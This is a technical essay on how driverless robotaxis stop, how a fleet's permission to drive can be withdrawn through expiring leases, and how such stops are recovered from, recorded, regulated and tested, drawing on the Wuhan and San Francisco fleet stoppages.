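*When Stopping Fails* argues that stopping is often not enough, because the people nearby may need the car to do something else. The paper lists eleven publicly reported incidents and attributes them to failures of perception, planning or control. In Austin, Texas, a robotaxi stopped in the road and obstructed an ambulance crew on its way to a mass shooting. Emergency workers eventually steered the car away. Pulling over can also obstruct a road. During severe weather, also in Austin, several robotaxis pulled over and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

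The examples show that such problems occur, but not how often. The paper acknowledges that its sample is small and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. It doesn't count stops that caused no trouble. Five of its examples come from a single legislative hearing, one concerns a delivery robot, and others, such as a car that drove away from the police, are not really about stopping.

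The paper also mentions a pedestrian pinned under a car's tyre as an example of a sudden stop causing more harm. If this refers to the Cruise crash, it conflicts with Exponent's analysis, which shows that the car dragged the pedestrian after it started moving again. Someone who blamed the stop might design a car that moves off even sooner.

The paper proposes that automated vehicles should be able to recognise gestures and signs of authority, follow spoken instructions that refer to their surroundings, and accept guidance from remote operators. A police officer at the scene could then tell a car to pull over at the kerb or drive behind a red car, instead of waiting for the company to answer the phone.

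Some of this technology exists. The paper cites a system that interpreted traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97 per cent of the time. It took about 0.6 seconds to interpret a gesture, during which a car at 30 km/h travels about 5 metres. But researchers tested such systems under controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures, and it is unclear how well they work in smoke, in bad weather or with an obstructed view. At 97 per cent accuracy, a fleet that encountered 1,000 gestures a day would misread about 30.

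The paper therefore recommends that the software estimate how confident it is that it understands an instruction and that the person giving it has the authority to do so. The car would also check that the instruction was feasible, lawful and safe before acting on it. These conditions are sensible, but the paper reviews other people's research and does not test a complete system that meets them.

The proposal would help most in the minutes after a stop. It would not have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, because nobody can interpret a scene and give an order in a twentieth of a second. Eight minutes after the impact, emergency workers used the car's communication system to ask remote staff to keep it in place. A car that understood the request directly could have responded even if no remote staff had answered.

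An instruction to stay still also needs less checking than an instruction to move. If a bystander shouts "There's someone under the car", a stopped car can safely stay where it is for a minute or two without confirming the claim. Before acting on a shout of "Drive forward", the car should check the space around it and, where possible, consult a remote operator. This would let the car accept urgent help from a stranger without letting a prankster drive it away.

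### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Talking with one car does not help much when a hundred others have also stopped. *When Stopping Fails* gives an early example from 2023, when about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets. They stood close together in the traffic lanes and could not clear the road.

The stoppage of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan, described earlier, was about ten times as large. Police confirmed that cars had stopped in the middle of roads, and they suspected a system failure. The accounts of rear-end collisions and waits of nearly two hours come from online videos and press reports.

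According to a more specific but unconfirmed account, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered an automatic stop wherever each car was. If so, the cars behaved as if they had a very short lease and could only stop in their lane when it ended. Letting them drive longer without a connection, or pull over by themselves, might have prevented much of the disruption.

If the fault was in software running on the cars, allowing them more time without a connection would not have helped. They might also have been unable to pull over, depending on which functions had failed. It is unclear from the evidence which explanation is right, so the Wuhan case is useful for understanding the consequences of a simultaneous stop, but not for proving that any particular remedy would have worked.

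The long wait does strengthen the case for leaving the lane where possible. If the wait in the earlier motorway example were two hours (7,200 seconds) instead of 30 minutes, the factor that limits how risky driving on may be would rise from about 27 to

7,200/67.5 = about 107.

An operator can send the nearest recovery crew to a single stopped car, but if 100 cars stop at once, most of them have to wait for a crew. The risk grows with each minute they stay in the lane.

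### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

The San Francisco incident began on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote operator to confirm its choice before it proceeds.

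Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark signals that day. But they sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in already congested streets. Waymo's Chinmay Jain testified that the cars had handled the early stages of the power cut, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The requests overloaded the remote assistance system as the evening went on.

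The number of cars involved is uncertain. Waymo didn't give a number in its account, and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company still hadn't disclosed one in January. After a public hearing on 2 March, the county transportation authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes.

ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* describes the figure differently, reporting that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car can stop several times, so the number of cars may have been much smaller. Waymo's national fleet has about 3,000 vehicles, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, so it seems unlikely that half of them stalled in one city.

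Counts of the cars that people had to move by hand differ less. SFCTA counts at least 63 such cases, and ABC7 News reports more than 60. Videos at the hearing showed fire engines and buses stuck behind stopped cars. In KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's emergency director says dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times. At least one caller waited 53 minutes for an answer.

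Waymo eventually paused its service in the area and ordered the cars to pull over and park so that they could return to their depots in waves. The company says it did this as officials were urging residents to stay off the streets. LightSource reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned Waymo to ask it to remove the cars immediately, so it is unclear who first proposed withdrawing them. Waymo said the cars completed most active trips before parking or returning to a depot (Fortune, 2025).

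Waymo is now giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures, coordinate more closely with the city and update its training for emergency workers. Fewer confirmation requests would make an overload less likely. But Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution, and removing some of them means the software will make more decisions without a human check.

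### How a queue of requests stops a fleet

A small excess of requests can strand many cars. KQED reports that Waymo employs 70 remote operators. Suppose that all 70 were on duty and each request took 30 seconds. Together they could answer 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrived every minute, the queue would grow by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars would be waiting, and a new request would take

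600/140 = about 4.3 minutes

to reach an operator. In this example, reducing the number of requests by 30 per cent would prevent the queue from forming at all. Waymo has not published the actual rates, so the calculation illustrates how an overload develops and does not reconstruct the events of that evening.

Blocked roads can make the queue of requests to operators harder to clear. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. An operator who answers requests in order may spend time on a car that can't move until one further down the queue moves. Smith suggests that companies need better ways to sort and assign requests, and may have to treat the cars as one system instead of as separate vehicles.

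Smith also considered two other explanations, that wireless communications had failed or that the cars had rejected the operators' advice. Waymo's account points to overload, but companies should prepare for all three. According to Fortune, Koopman called the disruption an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' own software had failed.

The incident also raises the question of whether waiting in a traffic lane should count as a safe fallback. Smith has proposed setting a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He argues that if a car pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 may be a more accurate classification for the system than Level 4.

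### One fault can end every permission

In San Francisco, the shared weakness was a group of remote operators. In Wuhan, it was a cloud service, if the unconfirmed account is right. With driving leases, it would be the server that renews them. If every car depends on that server, one fault there has the same effect as withdrawing permission from the whole fleet.

The annual total of needless stops would not show this danger clearly. In the earlier example, separate connection failures caused one needless stop an hour across a fleet of 1,000 cars, or 8,760 a year. If the lease server also failed once a year for long enough to end every lease, that would add only 1,000 stops, or about 11 per cent, to the total.

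But all 1,000 happen together. As each car in that example has between 40 and 60 seconds of its lease left when the server fails, cars begin to stop after 40 seconds, at a rate of

1,000/20 = 50 cars per second.

Within another 20 seconds, every car in the fleet has lost its permission. Neither the streets nor the recovery crews can handle that many stopped cars at once.

The remedies below are inferred from the lease design, and Waymo has not reported them. Their drawbacks are easiest to judge against the earlier limit of 92 seconds for a 60-second lease, which includes 32 seconds for clock error, the decision and the manoeuvre.

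### Spreading the expiry times

If the operator gives cars leases of different lengths, a server failure does not stop them all at the same moment. Suppose it spreads the lengths evenly between 60 seconds and 11 minutes (660 seconds). Cars would then run out of permission at a rate of about 100 a minute instead of 50 a second. If engineers restored the server after three minutes, about

(180 − 60)/600 = 20 per cent

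of the cars would have begun to stop, or 200 instead of 1,000. This ignores the few seconds since each car's last renewal.

However, if no stop order reached it, a car with the longest lease could keep driving for 660 + 1 + 1 + 30 = 692 seconds after the operator withdrew permission. The limit for the average car would be 392 seconds. As with tunnels, the longest leases should go to cars where stopping is most dangerous.

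Staggering renewal times alone would do little to spread out when leases expire, so the lease lengths have to differ. If every vehicle has a 60-second lease and renews it every 20 seconds, all the leases will expire within the same 20-second period if renewals stop, even if the requests were perfectly staggered.

### Driving longer without a connection

A simpler approach is to let every car continue for longer when renewals stop. If the lease lasted 10 minutes, cars would keep driving through a server fault that engineers repaired within nine. But the longest latency for a car that received no order would rise to 632 seconds, or about ten and a half minutes. An attacker could also keep a revoked car driving for longer by jamming its connection.

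The operator can reduce the danger during this extra time. After the first minute without a renewal, a car could refuse new passengers, avoid motorways and known roadworks, and drive more slowly. It would stay on the road for just as long, but a fault would be less likely to kill somebody. The car has to store these restrictions because the server cannot send them once the connection has failed.

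A second lease server adds much less delay. If either server can renew a lease, a fault in one does not stop the fleet, but a revocation takes full effect only when both have stopped renewing. If the second server receives the revocation 10 seconds after the first, the longest latency rises from 92 to 102 seconds.

The two servers should not share a power supply, a network provider or an untested software update, because they could then fail together, as identical backup systems in a car can. A second server does not help when the mobile network fails across a district, so the cars still need a fallback that works without a connection.

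### Pulling over without a connection

A car that can find a stopping place with its own map and sensors doesn't have to stop in the lane when its lease expires. But the farther it is allowed to drive, the longer the latency can be. For example, the 70-second drive to the motorway exit raised the longest latency to 132 seconds.

The same ability could limit the harm from an overloaded remote assistance service. A car that has waited a minute for an answer at a dark junction could cancel its request, turn into a quieter street if that is safe, and park. Waymo's order to its fleet relied on the cars' ability to pull over, but Waymo gave the order only after the congestion had built up. A car following a stored rule could act sooner, even if the company had not recognised the emergency.

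Some cars would still be unable to leave. A robotaxi boxed in by others has no path to the kerb, and one that has just hit a person must pass the safety check described above before it moves. Starting earlier would help keep cars from being boxed in, because the streets are emptier before a hundred cars have stopped in them.

### Limiting how many cars stop in one street

Cars that choose their own stopping places can easily choose the same one. If five cars each pick at random from ten parking spaces, the probability that all five choose different spaces is

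1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.30.

There is therefore a 70 per cent chance that at least two cars will head for the same space. The second to arrive can look for another, but that takes time and may bring it back into traffic.

The operator could prevent many such conflicts by including reserved stopping places in each lease renewal, so that the car has them even if the server then fails. A car at 50 km/h can travel more than 800 metres during a 60-second lease, so each renewal would have to list several places along the route, and the operator would have to assign each place to only one car at a time. The car's sensors would still have to confirm that a place was free, since an ordinary driver may have parked there.

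Suppose a street has room for four cars to stop, and a fifth has to continue to the next street, 300 metres away. At 30 km/h, this takes 36 seconds. If that street is full too, the car needs another 36 seconds to reach a third. Its longest latency is then 92 + 72 = 164 seconds.

Alternatively, the dispatcher could limit how many robotaxis enter a street. If there are never more robotaxis in the street than places for them to stop, revocation does not become any slower. This would inconvenience passengers instead, because their cars may have to take a longer route or pick them up around the corner. The limit would be most useful in narrow streets, near hospitals and fire stations, and at large events.

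| Remedy | Effect if the lease server fails | Longest revocation latency in the example |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 1,000 cars begin to stop within 20 seconds of one another | 92 s |
| Leases of 1 to 11 minutes | About 100 cars begin to stop each minute | 692 s |
| 10-minute leases for all cars | Nothing, if engineers repair the fault within about nine minutes | 632 s |
| Second lease server | Nothing, unless both servers fail | 102 s |
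| Longer pullover without a connection | All cars stop, but fewer in traffic lanes | 132 s |
| Reserved places up to two streets further on | All cars stop, but spread over several streets | 164 s |

The second server and the local pullover offer the best protection relative to the delay they add. Longer leases are harder to justify because an operator must choose their length before knowing how urgently it might need to withdraw permission.

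A moderate combination might use two servers, leases of one to three minutes and 70 seconds for the pullover. The longest latency would be

180 + 10 + 1 + 1 + 70 = 262 seconds,

or a little over four minutes. This limit applies only to cars that don't receive a stop order. A car that receives one after a second would stop within 72 seconds.

### Withdrawing permission from a whole fleet on purpose

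An operator that sends a stop order to every car at once can cause the same congestion as a server fault. If the reason allows, it can stop the cars in stages, as Waymo did when it brought its parked cars back to their depots in waves. For 1,000 cars, an order to 100 cars a minute takes ten minutes. Using the earlier formula for trips that end gradually, the additional driving is about

½ × 1,000 × 10/60 = 83 car-hours.

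The operator can reduce the risk of those 83 hours by choosing which cars stop first. If the fault concerns roadworks, cars heading towards roadworks should stop first, and cars on streets with free parking spaces can stop before those on crowded streets. The last car's revocation latency increases by up to ten minutes, which the regulator would have to accept in advance. For a fault as urgent as failing brakes, the operator should order every car to stop immediately and warn the emergency services which streets the cars are likely to block.

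## What happens after the stop, and how withdrawal is recorded and tested

A vehicle that has stopped safely still has to leave, whether it drives itself, a person drives it or a recovery lorry takes it away. If someone has withdrawn its permission, it must not set off again merely because its systems work. An investigator needs to find out who ended the permission, when, and how long the vehicle took to stop.

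### Why a healthy car must not restart itself

Under European Commission rules, a vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. After a collision, the automated driving system can resume normal operation only after self-checks or an operator have confirmed that the vehicle is in a safe operational state. Self-checks alone are enough in both cases. According to Kröger and Brettin, however, the international standard ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before a vehicle resumes.

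A car that stopped because its permission ended would pass every self-check immediately and could drive off within seconds, so it also needs new permission before driving again.

| Reason for the stop | What shows that the car is fit to drive | Who must renew the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Rain outside the ODD | Sensors and weather data | Nobody, if the permission is still valid |
| Lost link, so the lease ran out | Self-checks and a working link | The issuer, with a new lease |
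| Passenger asked to stop | Self-checks | The passenger, by agreeing to continue |
| Operator withdrew a faulty software version | Tests of the repaired version | The operator |
| Regulator suspended the service | Evidence that satisfies the regulator | The regulator, then the operator |

These assignments are design suggestions. In the last case, the legal reinstatement has to come before any new lease.

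A stop order also has to cancel the lease that the car already holds. Suppose the order arrives five seconds into a 60-second lease and the car takes 31 seconds to respond and stop. The lease then has

60 − 5 − 31 = 24 seconds

left, which a healthy car could use to set off again. To prevent this, the order should include the sequence number of the current lease, and the car should reject that lease and all earlier ones. The car must keep the number in memory when it loses power, or switching it off and on would undo the revocation.

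The new UN rules do not fully settle what happens after a stop. A British paper from September 2026, catalogued by GlobalAutoRegs, lists open questions that include the deactivation of ADS features after a stop and the duties that remain afterwards.

Sometimes a vehicle has to move after a collision before anyone can verify the state of its ADS, for example to let an ambulance through. A proposal for guidance on the UN rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would then let a suitable user take control or a road safety agent, such as a police officer, drive the vehicle manually. Neither option would restore the ADS's permission to drive.

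### Stay, move or rejoin traffic

Kröger and Brettin examine what a remote operator should do with a stopped private car. The operator can leave it where it is, return it to traffic, or let it "limp", which means driving a short way with reduced capability. The best choice depends on where the car stands and why it stopped.

| Where the car stands | After a technical failure | After leaving its ODD or an unexpected event |
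|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane | Limp to the shoulder, if the car can do so safely | Check immediately whether the trip can continue |
| Motorway shoulder | Rejoin traffic if possible; otherwise stay or limp to an exit | Stay, limp to an exit, or rejoin traffic if the cause has gone |
| Lane on an urban or rural road | Move to the roadside, unless moving adds risk | Move slowly to the roadside, if this is safe outside the ODD |
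| Side of an urban or rural road | Stay while somebody arranges a repair | Stay, or rejoin traffic if the cause has gone |

Even a short move out of a motorway lane can increase the danger. The operator's connection may fail halfway, or the fault may make the car swerve into a faster lane. Other drivers who have got used to the car being stationary may not expect it to move.

Kröger and Brettin add that an operator may reasonably keep a working car on a motorway shoulder because rejoining fast traffic is too dangerous. The size of the gap it needs shows why. Suppose the car pulls out from a standstill and accelerates at a constant rate a until it matches the traffic speed v. This takes v/a seconds, in which it travels v²/2a while a vehicle behind it travels v²/a. The gap between them therefore shrinks by

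v²/a − v²/2a = v²/2a.

When a stopped car pulls out into traffic moving at 100 km/h and accelerates at 2 m/s², the gap to the vehicle behind shrinks by 27.8²/4, or 193 metres, before their speeds match. The initial gap must also include a safe following distance. In 30 km/h traffic, the gap shrinks by only 17 metres. A car that can speed up along an empty shoulder before merging needs a smaller gap.

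After permission ends, the car isn't allowed to rejoin traffic, even if it is able to. The operator can leave it in place or have it make a short move under the limited authority that covers the safe stop. If the lease lapsed only because the link was lost, a new lease may be the quickest way to get the car off a dangerous shoulder.

An operator who has had little to do for hours may suddenly have to understand a traffic situation through cameras, talk to the passengers and judge whether a partly defective car can move. Several cars may need help at once, and most of the information comes from the stopped car's own sensors, which may be faulty. Kröger and Brettin consider mistakes likely, though they expect fewer as operators gain experience.

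The operator's powers vary by country. In Germany, the car can propose several manoeuvres for the operator to choose from. In Switzerland, if the ADS cannot leave the MRC by itself, only a driver at the scene may move the car.

Kröger and Brettin based their analysis partly on "scenario trees", flow charts of yes-or-no questions about what could happen after a stop. They drew these for five of their nearly 30 reasons for stopping, in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. The trees don't include probabilities, and their risk levels are illustrative. The method is useful for finding decisions a designer has overlooked, but it can't show how often limping is safer than staying.

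After a stop, both leaving the vehicle where it is and moving it may be unacceptably dangerous, which could also create legal problems for the operator. The rules do not explain how to remove a vehicle whose fault persists, or what to do with one that has lost only part of its equipment, such as a backup power supply.

### Passengers, manual recovery and towing

Ending the permission to drive must not disable the doors, the lights or the call to the remote operator. On a motorway shoulder, however, unlocking every door could let a passenger step into traffic. Kröger and Brettin's scenarios led them to suggest "smart" door locks, among other improvements. Such a lock might release the doors facing away from traffic first and keep an emergency exit available on the other side.

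Some driverless vehicles have manual controls only for maintenance or for recovery after a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). The European Commission limits manual driving in these vehicles to 6 km/h. The driver may sit inside or use a remote control within 10 metres of the vehicle and in direct line of sight. Unless the ADS has failed, it must keep detecting obstacles and help the driver stop before hitting one.

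At 6 km/h, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² stops in about 35 centimetres. It can reach a side street 60 metres away in 36 seconds, but it would need 15 minutes to reach a motorway exit 1.5 kilometres away. A 6 km/h limit is therefore suitable for clearing a junction but not for leaving a motorway.

Manual recovery doesn't need permission for automated driving, but it relies on the ADS to detect obstacles. A withdrawal that switched off the sensors would make recovery more dangerous. The ADS itself drives during the low-speed move that a remote operator can request, so the terms of the permission have to allow that move after a withdrawal.

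A car with a driver's seat is easier to recover because a licensed driver can switch it to manual mode and drive it away at normal speed. The European Commission's valet parking rules expressly allow a car to leave its MRC in this way. The ADS should remain locked during the drive and after the driver parks.

Otherwise, the car may need a tow. Its parking brake should be on, so the recovery crew needs a way to release it without activating the ADS. The European Commission requires an operating manual with instructions for operators and public authorities in case of failure, and the manual could explain how to release the brake. The revocation should stay in effect during and after the tow so that the car doesn't resume its trip once the crew has unloaded it.

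### What the vehicle records

Whenever the ADS is active, a vehicle approved under the European Commission's rules must record the following events, where they apply to it.

| Subject | Recorded events |
|---|---|
| Control of the ADS | Activation or re-initialisation; deactivation |
| Remote operator | Request from the ADS to the operator; request or input from the operator |
| Safe stop | Start of the MRM; arrival at the MRC |
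| Danger | Start and end of emergency operation; detected collision; signal that triggers the crash recorder |
| Faults | Failure of the ADS; failure of another vehicle system |
| Lane changes | Start, end or abandonment of a lane change; start and end of an intentional lane crossing |

Each entry contains the date, the time to the nearest second (accurate to plus or minus one second), the GPS position, the software version and, "as appropriate", the reason. The vehicle needs to keep most lane-change entries only if they fall within the 30 seconds before an event such as a collision.

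The manufacturer must protect the records against manipulation and make them readable without the vehicle's main power supply. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest ones, so an operator should copy the records soon after a revocation.

These records describe the stop well but reveal little about the decision behind it. Consider a regulator who withdraws a permission at noon.

| Time | Event | In the vehicle's required record? |
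|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The regulator decides to withdraw permission | No |
| 12:04:10 | An employee of the operator enters the withdrawal | No |
| 12:04:11 | The server sends a stop order | No |
| 12:04:12 | The car receives the order | Yes, if it counts as remote operator input |
| 12:04:13 | The car starts its MRM | Yes |
| 12:04:43 | The car reaches its MRC | Yes |

An investigator who had only the vehicle's record would conclude that the withdrawal took 31 seconds. It actually took 4 minutes and 43 seconds, and nearly all of that time was spent in an office.

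The required list has no entry for when permission is granted or expires, when a lease renewal fails, or who ended the permission. A passenger's request to stop might appear only as the reason for the MRM. Leaving the MRC isn't a separate event, although an entry for re-initialisation may mark it. The car also can't record a stop order that it never receives.

The operator's server would have to supply the missing entries. For each withdrawal, it could record who decided, who entered the decision, the lease number, the times of both actions and the car's signed confirmation. An investigator could match the two records by lease number. The server could immediately send the regulator a copy to keep the operator from rewriting its record later.

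The Commission requires the crash recorder to keep at least the last 30 seconds of ADS events before the trigger. To protect privacy, this extract gives times relative to the trigger and omits the date and anything that identifies the vehicle or its user. The extract alone can't show whether a crash happened before or after a regulator's notice, so investigators would also need the full record.

The UN rules provide for a separate data recorder for automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes time-stamped records of activation, deactivation, departures from the ODD and fallback responses. It also describes more detailed motion and sensor data around events such as collisions. An April 2026 proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after.

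In the Cruise crash of October 2023, the robotaxi came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after it hit the pedestrian. Image recording triggered only by the impact would have ended 1.8 seconds before that. If a vehicle might move again after a collision, recording should continue until it has stayed still for some time.

Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would make recorded ADS activation and deactivation data available on the display of vehicles with manual controls, but data protection rules would restrict access to the times. An owner could then check whether the ADS had been active, but not necessarily when.

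### Reporting failed stops under the UN rules

UN Regulation No. 185, which is not yet in force, relies more on the manufacturer's safety management and on monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs. The reporting requirements for manufacturers are therefore very important, because authorities may learn of a weakness only after the vehicles are on the road.

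One reportable event is an ADS's failure to achieve a "mitigated risk condition" when it needs one. In a proposal of 26 April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International observed that the regulation did not require a report if the vehicle achieved that condition in an unsafe place. The regulation also did not require a report under this heading for conflicts with other traffic while the vehicle was stopped there, and it did not define an unsafe stopping place.

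If a hundred robotaxis stopped in traffic lanes, as in Wuhan, each might have reached its required condition, and the manufacturer could report no failed stops even though the fleet had blocked the streets.

SAE's observation was about the draft, and the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the final version two months later. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the last changes mentions the fallback requirements and the data recorder but no change to this reporting duty. The summary is too brief to rule one out, so a manufacturer should check Annex 3 of the final regulation before relying on SAE's reading.

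The guidance has since moved in the direction SAE described. In July, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the experts who removed the chosen stopping place from the guidance on failed stops also added an example, under which a failure would include a vehicle that does not reach a safe state in the way its manufacturer described in the safety case. A stop in the lane might then be reportable if the manufacturer had promised to use the shoulder where one is free, while manufacturers that promised less would have less to report.

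Other reporting headings may cover some problems with a withdrawal. GlobalAutoRegs summarises one proposal that lists interrupted remote interaction as an example of a communication issue, and another that would treat remote intervention that departs from the safety case as an example of non-compliance. But the experts agreed to give no guidance on reporting cases in which an ADS needed remote help with a driving situation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers may therefore count such cases differently, which would make their figures hard to compare.

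### Tests that already exist

The European Commission's approval tests for automated valet parking come closest to testing a withdrawal. The steps of the outside override test described earlier set no time limit for stopping and don't check whether the car stays in its MRC until it has permission to leave.

In a second override test, someone inside the moving car operates the controls, and the driving must continue according to the strategy the manufacturer has declared. Strategies could differ between manufacturers, for instance in whether touching the brake pedal ends automated driving.

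In a third test, engineers interrupt the wireless link between the car and the car park's equipment and, if necessary, wait until the system treats the loss as permanent. This resembles an expiring lease, although the cause is a technical failure. Another test checks that the parking system does not activate when the car park supplies unsuitable information. A similar test could check that a car rejects an invalid lease.

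The manufacturer selects the tests that fit the car's ODD, and the approval authority sets the pass criteria and can request extra scenarios within the ODD. An authority could therefore add a limit on stopping time for a particular system, but another might choose a different limit.

BSI describes a standard with test procedures for the two simplest stopping manoeuvres, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. The standard covers the time from the start of the manoeuvre until the vehicle reaches its MRC. It does not cover the decision to start the manoeuvre or anything after the stop.

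### A test plan for the whole chain

This proposed plan combines these parts, using the earlier example of a 60-second lease, renewed every 20 seconds, with a maximum revocation latency of 92 seconds. Engineers could run thousands of variations in simulation, repeat the most difficult ones on a closed track and then test a few cars on quiet roads.

| Fault introduced | What the car should do |
|---|---|
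| Stop renewals and lose the stop order | Stand still within 92 seconds |
| Lose one message in ten at random | Continue its trip |
| Set the clock back or forward | Keep to the time limit or refuse to set off |
| Let the lease expire during a lane change to the shoulder | Finish the lane change and stop |
| Block the chosen stopping place | Choose another place within the time limit |
| Restart the computer and resend an old lease after the stop | Stay where it is |

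Lost messages can cause needless stops. If a car tries to renew a 60-second lease every 20 seconds, it gets two chances before the lease expires, at 20 and 40 seconds. If one attempt in ten fails at random, both fail with a probability of 0.1², or 1 per cent. With about 160 successful renewals an hour, each car would make about 1.6 needless stops an hour. If the car instead retries every five seconds after a failed attempt, it gets eight chances, and the probability that all eight fail is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. Real losses tend to come in bursts, so the test should also include long gaps in reception.

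Engineers should test the car with its clock shifted both before and during a trip. If someone sets the clock back an hour before the trip, the start time in a new lease appears to be in the future, and the car should refuse to set off. If the clock is set back during the trip, the car has already passed that check, and it could drive for an extra hour if it relies on the time of day.

Testers should let the lease expire while the car is halfway between two lanes. The car must not lose steering or braking when this happens. Testers should also send a valid renewal at that moment. If the car was stopping only because it had lost its link, it may then continue its trip. If it has received a stop order, it should still come to a standstill unless it receives a grant issued after that order.

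If a parked lorry blocks the chosen lay-by, the car must find a stopping place further ahead. If the next suitable place is 600 metres beyond the lay-by, reaching it at 50 km/h takes another 43 seconds, which raises the longest latency from 92 to 135 seconds. A car that must stop within 92 seconds has to use a worse place nearby.

After the stop, engineers can try to restart the car by clearing a simulated fault, switching the power off and on, restoring the radio link and replaying an old lease. The car should stay still each time. They should then issue a valid new lease while a dummy lies beside or partly under the car. The valet parking rules contain a similar test, in which a parked car must not set off when a small object is close to it.

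### What to measure

Four measures cover the main ways in which a withdrawal can go wrong.

- For revocation latency, the longest value matters more than the average, because one very late stop would barely change the average of a large fleet.
- The share of stops outside traffic lanes is the number of such stops divided by all stops. Testers should calculate it separately for motorways and city streets.
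- Needless stops are those that happen although nobody has withdrawn permission and the car has no other reason to stop. A rate per 1,000 driving hours allows comparison between fleets.
- Unauthorised restarts are cases in which the ADS moves the car away after a withdrawal without a fresh grant. The target is zero.

Testers should report the measures together, because a longer lease or a longer search for a lay-by improves one of them but increases latency.

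Even a test series without any unauthorised restarts can't prove that the probability is zero. If p is the probability of such a restart in one trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives, for small p,

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a restart, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the probability of a restart is below about 1 per cent per trial. They need about 3,000 trials without a restart to lower that limit to 0.1 per cent, and the faults in those trials have to resemble the ones that occur in service.

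Neither the European rules nor Kröger and Brettin give measured values for any of the four. The 17-second median from the V2X certificate simulation described earlier measures how soon other vehicles can ignore a revoked sender, so it isn't a revocation latency for driving. Operators may have better figures in their records.

With enough records of stopped vehicles, researchers could test whether a fleet's share of stops in traffic lanes predicts how often other vehicles hit its cars. A European Commission presentation of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested other safety indicators in this way on a driving dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, following distance scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision 0.832.
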